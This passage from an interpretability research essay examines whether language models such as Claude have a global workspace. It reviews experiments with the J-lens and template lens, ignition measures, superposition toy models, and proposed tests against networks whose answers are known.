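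One variant tested whether a single message can serve several readers. A source module with information about who held what sent one packet to three receivers, which had information about people's locations, colours and access rights. When the researchers replaced the whole packet, all three receivers gave answers that combined the new packet with their own information in 84 per cent of 1,024 trials, compared with 3 per cent without the replacement. This is the closest published match to the prediction of one workspace. But a packet can hold several directions, so the result would be the same if the source wrote a separate copy of the name for each receiver. Ruling this out would require replacing parts of the packet one at a time.

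The paper's test of a pretrained transformer had only one reader. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote a name and later looked it up in a table of codes. Replacing the name's representation raised the number of combined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. The researchers already knew where the name was stored, but in Claude they would have to rely on directions found by a lens.

Researchers could still test Claude's J-space with a question that has three possible answers. A prompt could hint at France without naming it, state that the French envoy wears green and the Chinese envoy red, and ask what the hinted country's envoy wears. A donor prompt could hint at China and state that the Chinese envoy wears blue. Researchers would then transplant the J-space component for the hinted country from the donor prompt into the first. "Green" would mean that the transplant had no effect on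 the answer, "blue" that it carried over the donor's answer, and "red" that the model combined the new country with the facts in its own prompt. Invented facts would also avoid a problem with real ones. The vector for "France" may already contain part of "Paris", but a vector averaged over unrelated passages can't contain a colour made up for one prompt.

### Whether a sharp switch needs a workspace

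Ignition predicts that a content enters the workspace suddenly as the evidence for it grows. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests this with sentences in which the input vector of a country is a mixture of two countries' vectors:

(1 − α) e_B + α e_A

where e_A and e_B are the two vectors and α runs from 0 to 1. The position of the activation h between the pure-B state h_B and the pure-A state h_A is

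share = (h − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / |h_A − h_B|²

This share follows α smoothly in the early layers and jumps between 0 and 1 from about layer 38.

The researchers then measured how much α had to change to take the share from 10 to 90 per cent. They did this separately for the two countries' J-lens directions and for what was left after they removed the sixteen most active J-lens vectors. The required change fell steeply in both cases between about layers 21 and 42. For the J-lens directions, it was always somewhat smaller and reached its minimum at an earlier layer.

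They also looked at the most ambiguous mixture for each pair of countries. In the early layers, the shares for individual sentences clustered around 0.5. About halfway through the network, most of the J-space shares were near 0 or 1, so one country dominated in most sentences. Many of the shares outside the J-space were still near 0.5 at that depth, but by the middle of the workspace layers they had also moved toward 0 or 1, though less cleanly.

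A workspace that selects a content and then broadcasts it would produce this order, but part of the difference has a simpler explanation. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the original mixture of input vectors stays in it unless a later layer cancels it. That remnant varies smoothly with α and would make the switch outside the J-space look more gradual even without a workspace. The sharpening also began well before layer 38, where the J-lens starts to return readable words.

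A network can switch sharply between two features without a workspace. In the toy model's triangle, three features share two dimensions, at 120 degrees to one another. Suppose two of them are active, with strengths α and 1 − α. Their readings are 1.5α − 0.5 and 1 − 1.5α, and the ReLU sets negative readings to zero, so the weaker feature disappears whenever its strength is a third or less. If the layer then rescales the strengths to add up to 1, the first feature's share becomes 3α − 1, limited to the range from 0 to 1. A share of 55 per cent becomes 65 per cent after one such layer, 95 per cent after two and 100 per cent after three. The range of α over which the share rises from 10 to 90 per cent shrinks from 0.8 to 0.27, 0.09 and 0.03.

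This network has no broadcast and no limited store. It switches sharply because each layer discards weak readings, which is useful in superposition anyway because it removes interference. Superposition can therefore produce something that looks like ignition. The calculation does not show that Claude's switch arises this way. It also does not explain why the switch in Claude sharpened mostly over one band of layers, since in the calculation it sharpens from the first layer.

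Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, looked for abrupt changes in twelve open models. Rahbar trained a simple classifier, or probe, at every layer to answer seven kinds of question about the text, such as whether a determiner agrees with its noun. The inputs ranged from intact to fully masked in six steps. For each combination Rahbar fitted an S-shaped curve to the probe's accuracy across the layers ℓ:

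f(ℓ) = y_min + (y_max − y_min) / (1 + exp(−β(ℓ − ℓ₀)))

The index is the steepness β. To check whether it only reflected the probes' capacity to memorize, Rahbar shuffled the labels, leaving the probes nothing real to learn. In the eleven models for which this control finished, β averaged 113.1 with the true labels and 11.8 with shuffled ones. Across the full set of models, β averaged 130.0 in ordinary transformers and 68.7 in the two Mamba models, which process text without attention.

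The shuffled-label control shows that the rise in accuracy reflects real information about language, but not that the rise is an ignition, because shuffling the labels removes the information along with any transition. A better control would be a network that learns the task and is known to have no workspace. Mamba is the closest substitute, but it isn't known to lack a workspace, and its smaller version scored 111.5, higher than two of the transformers.

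The measure also works poorly for steep curves. Rahbar's formula for the number of layers between 10 and 90 per cent of the rise is 4.39/β, which gives 0.04 layers for β = 113. The probes sample the network once per layer, so they cannot distinguish a transition that narrow from a step. Rahbar capped β at 300, and 116 of the 504 fits reached that limit. Without those fits, the gap between transformers and Mamba remained, at 77.2 for transformers and 36.4 for Mamba.

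More importantly, the index measures sudden change across layers at a single stimulus strength, whereas ignition is a sudden change in response as the stimulus gradually gets stronger. Rahbar predicted that stronger inputs would give steeper curves, but the data did not confirm this. Several models had their steepest curves at weak inputs, where the fits are least reliable. The prediction that larger models would have steeper curves also failed. Rahbar suggests that larger models may use superposition to represent more features at once and so spread them over more layers. If so, superposition could lower the index even in a model with real ignition, but Rahbar did not test this.

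Rahbar had also expected the highest score from Huginn, which applies the same block of layers repeatedly and is the closest of the twelve models to the brain's loops. Huginn scored 111.0 across depth, below the transformers' average, and 234.8 across its repetitions. Rahbar takes the second score as support for the original prediction, but chose to measure across repetitions after the first result.

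A more decisive version of the ambiguous-input experiment would test several uses of the same content. Researchers could put the ambiguous country early in the text and follow it with a question about its capital, language, continent or name. In a transformer, later text cannot change the activations at earlier tokens, so all four questions would start from the same state. If there is one workspace, all four answers for a given sentence should be about the same country. If four unconnected processes each settled on either country with equal probability, all four would agree in only one sentence in eight. Agreement would not prove that there is one workspace, because an early layer could select one country and then pass separate copies to each process. Researchers would need to combine this test with the split of the vector.

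### Competition and selection

The contents of a workspace with limited capacity should also compete with each other. In Claude, a concept and a sum the model was doing silently seldom appeared at the same token in the J-lens. Two concepts held in mind appeared together at 46 per cent of the relevant tokens, close to the 53 per cent in the control. Competition therefore seems to depend on whether the model is computing something.

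Part of the competition may come from the measurement. The researchers counted a content as present if it was among the ten highest J-lens readings, so whenever one word enters the list another drops out, even if it is as strong as before. The two held concepts show that this does not always happen, but measuring the strength of each content directly would avoid the problem.

In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) studied selection in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They extended the J-lens to both the part of the model that processes the image and the part that processes language. Both lenses translate activations into the same vocabulary, so they can look for "bicycle" in one patch of a photograph and again just before the model answers.

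Huang and Wang made two changes to the method. Image tokens greatly outnumber text tokens, so a plain average would mostly reflect the image. In the lens for the language part, they therefore gave image, text and formatting tokens equal total weight. They also found that the same uninformative words topped the list for many different images, above the name of the object. They corrected this by subtracting the average activation for a set of ordinary photographs. A lens can thus also show false content when a strong reading reflects something common to all inputs.

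Before the model answered, the lens found different concepts depending on the question. Swapping these concepts could redirect answers that needed several steps of reasoning, and the effects generally grew when the researchers used a set of tokens for each concept instead of a single token. When they trained a model to connect images with language, concepts became readable early in training, but the model learned only later to select them reliably according to the question. Similar patterns appeared in several families of models.

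During training, a concept can become readable before the model can select it, so readability and selection are separate properties, and a mixture and a workspace both have to explain them. But selecting a concept according to the question does not require a shared store, because attention could copy the object's colour when the question is about colour. To show competition, researchers would have to strengthen one concept while keeping the image and question the same, and check whether other concepts weaken by more than the overlap of their directions predicts.

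### What decides which contents enter next

In the strict version of the workspace view, the current contents help determine what enters next. A mixture has no such shared control. Existing experiments on Claude mostly show that the prompt controls entry. When Sonnet 4.5 had to predict the next word of a passage with British spelling, it chose "colour", but the name of the dialect appeared in the J-lens at few or no positions. When the researchers asked it to name the dialect, the name appeared at several positions in the same passage. A separate circuit for naming dialects could produce this result without help from the contents of a workspace.

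Gurnee and colleagues say they have not identified how representations enter the J-space. They suspect something like attentional selection, since the same information enters or stays out depending on the task.

The small model with four modules shows what evidence for such a mechanism could look like. A module's next reading of its memory depends on the broadcast, so the researchers tested whether replacing the broadcast message changed the output by changing that reading. When they kept the replacement message but restored the receiving module's original memory queries, the original output returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. When they kept the original message and installed only the queries that the replacement had caused, they reproduced the replacement's effect in 2,047 cases. With a donor example in which a third person, Cara, got the football, the queries alone produced the answer for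 Cara in 572 of 586 cases. The broadcast thus determined what the module retrieved next. The designers had also given the model a direct path from the broadcast into the receiving module's state, but in training the model learned to use the path through the memory queries.

This is still not quite shared entry, because the last retrieval goes to the answer, not back into the workspace. In Claude, researchers could inject a content, keep the prompt fixed, and record which other contents appear at later layers. They could then restore the original attention patterns of the heads that relay J-space contents. If the later contents returned to normal, the current contents would have acted through attention.

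Overlap between vectors would complicate the experiment. Suppose researchers inject a vector of length 0.2 into an activation of length 1, and the vector has an overlap of 0.3 with another word's vector. The injection immediately raises that word's reading by 0.06, about the amount that the earlier estimate gave for an actual J-space content. To count as entry, the word's reading would have to rise by more than this, or rise after a delay of several layers. Researchers should also inject a vector that has the same overlap but represents nothing in the J-space, and subtract its effect. The strongest evidence would be an effect on an unrelated task. For example, a sum held in the workspace might delay the entry of a rhyme. If the sum affected only later steps of the same calculation, a chain of arithmetic circuits would explain the result as well as a workspace would.

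### Networks with known answers

All these tests rely on methods whose error rates in large models are unknown. Researchers could measure error rates on networks they build with and without a workspace.

Two existing studies do part of this. In one, the three-answer test correctly classified all the small networks built to relay or combine messages, where the answers were known. But the 4,096 cases came from four networks, and a method that failed on half of all such networks would still get four right one time in sixteen. In the other, Ostrow and colleagues studied small transformers that contained a known mixture of three independent processes, but did not test them for report or reasoning.

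Neither study varied superposition. The workspace models differed in what each module could read, how the output worked, how messages travelled and what data they trained on, but not in how many features shared each dimension. A fuller design would vary the structure and the overlap separately:

| | Little overlap | Heavy overlap |
|---|---|---|
| All processes communicate through one limited store | A method should find the workspace | A method that finds none has missed it because of overlap |
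| Each kind of content has its own channel | A method should find no workspace | A method that finds one has mistaken overlap for broadcast |

The experimenters could control overlap as Elhage and colleagues did, by increasing the number of features relative to the number of dimensions and making each feature active less often. They would then replace messages in the channels they had built to check whether each trained network used them, since an earlier model did not use its broadcast. Next they would randomly rotate every network's activation space and adjust the weights to match, so that no channel lined up with particular neurons. Finally, they would give the networks to researchers who did not know which was which, and count each method's misses and false alarms.

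The number of networks matters more than the number of questions. To establish with 95 per cent confidence that a method raises false alarms in fewer than 10 per cent of networks without a workspace, researchers would need to test it on at least 29 such networks and get no false alarms. A method with a 10 per cent false-alarm rate would pass all 29 with probability 0.9²⁹, just under 5 per cent. Training that many networks is practical at a few million parameters each. It would be harder to show that the rates carry over to models thousands of times larger, in which any workspace would have arisen in training.

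An easier first step would be to apply the J-lens to the model that barely used its broadcast. That model's output stage can read the workspace directly, so the lens might well find directions there that affect the model's words. If it did, researchers would have an example of reportable contents in a broadcast that the other modules do not need.

### Agreement between methods

The remaining test asks whether different methods lead to the same directions. On questions with an unspoken step that has a one-token name, the template lens and the J-lens perform about equally well on Claude. The template lens uses average activations before a word and no derivatives, so the two methods seem independent. But they are closely related mathematically. If x is normally distributed with mean μ and covariance Σ, Stein's lemma states that for any smooth function g

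average of ∇g(x) = Σ⁻¹ · average of g(x)(x − μ)

If g is the probability that the model says a certain word, the left side is roughly the J-lens vector for that word and the right side is roughly that word's template. If x is a single normal variable with mean 0 and variance 2, and g(x) = x³, both sides equal 6.

Real activations are not normally distributed, so the agreement between the lenses still makes it less likely that either is badly distorted. But it is little help in detecting mixtures, because both methods average over contexts. If a model has separate copies of "France" for different questions, both lenses can return the same blend.

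Disagreement between the template lens and the J-lens can also be useful, because a word that only one lens shows is a good candidate for a false reading or for content that the other misses. Gurnee and colleagues found that a few words appeared near the top of the template lens's list in many transcripts where they seemed irrelevant, and removed those words from its vocabulary. When the model's next word was in that vocabulary, the template lens ranked it in its top ten only 67 per cent of the time at the last layer, where the J-lens was more reliable.

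Sparse autoencoders offer a more independent comparison, since their training uses neither word probabilities nor effects on output. One feature in Claude responds to numerical limits, such as a variable that must lie between 0 and 1. Its J-lens readings are forms of "limit" in several languages, so one direction stands for what the J-lens treats as several words. After excluding features that mainly produce the next word, the researchers found that at most about 15 per cent of the dictionary was aligned with the J-space at any layer. But they used the J-lens to decide which features were aligned, so this number doesn't independently confirm the boundary of the workspace.

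Similar directions are also weaker evidence of agreement than they look. In 4,096 dimensions, an overlap of 0.3 is about nineteen times what two random directions typically have, but only 9 per cent of one vector's squared length lies along the other. Even an overlap of 0.71 can come from a mixture. Suppose a model has two copies of "France" at right angles, one for capitals and one for languages. If the J-lens returns an equal blend of the two, and a method trained only on questions about capitals returns the first copy, the overlap between the two results is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

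Researchers could remove from the J-lens vector everything that lies along the other method's direction, then swap what remains. In this example, the remainder is the copy for languages, so swapping it would change the answers about languages but not those about capitals. If there were only one content and the methods differed through estimation error, swapping the remainder should have no systematic effect. In the experiments on Claude, researchers compared J-space parts with remainders, but these were parts of a whole concept, and the researchers did not sort the effects by which process read the parts.

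Gurnee and colleagues also compare two candidate workspaces, F and G, using the distances d_F(x) and d_G(x) from an activation x to each. They count the candidates as close if the root mean square of d_F(x) − d_G(x) is small. This measure can also make a mixture look like agreement. Suppose F is the half-line along (1, 0), G is the half-line along (0, 1), and the model always activates both directions equally, so that its states are (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on. Each state is as far from F as from G, so the measure is zero although the candidates share no direction. Comparing the nearest points in F and G, and then swapping along each, would reveal the difference.
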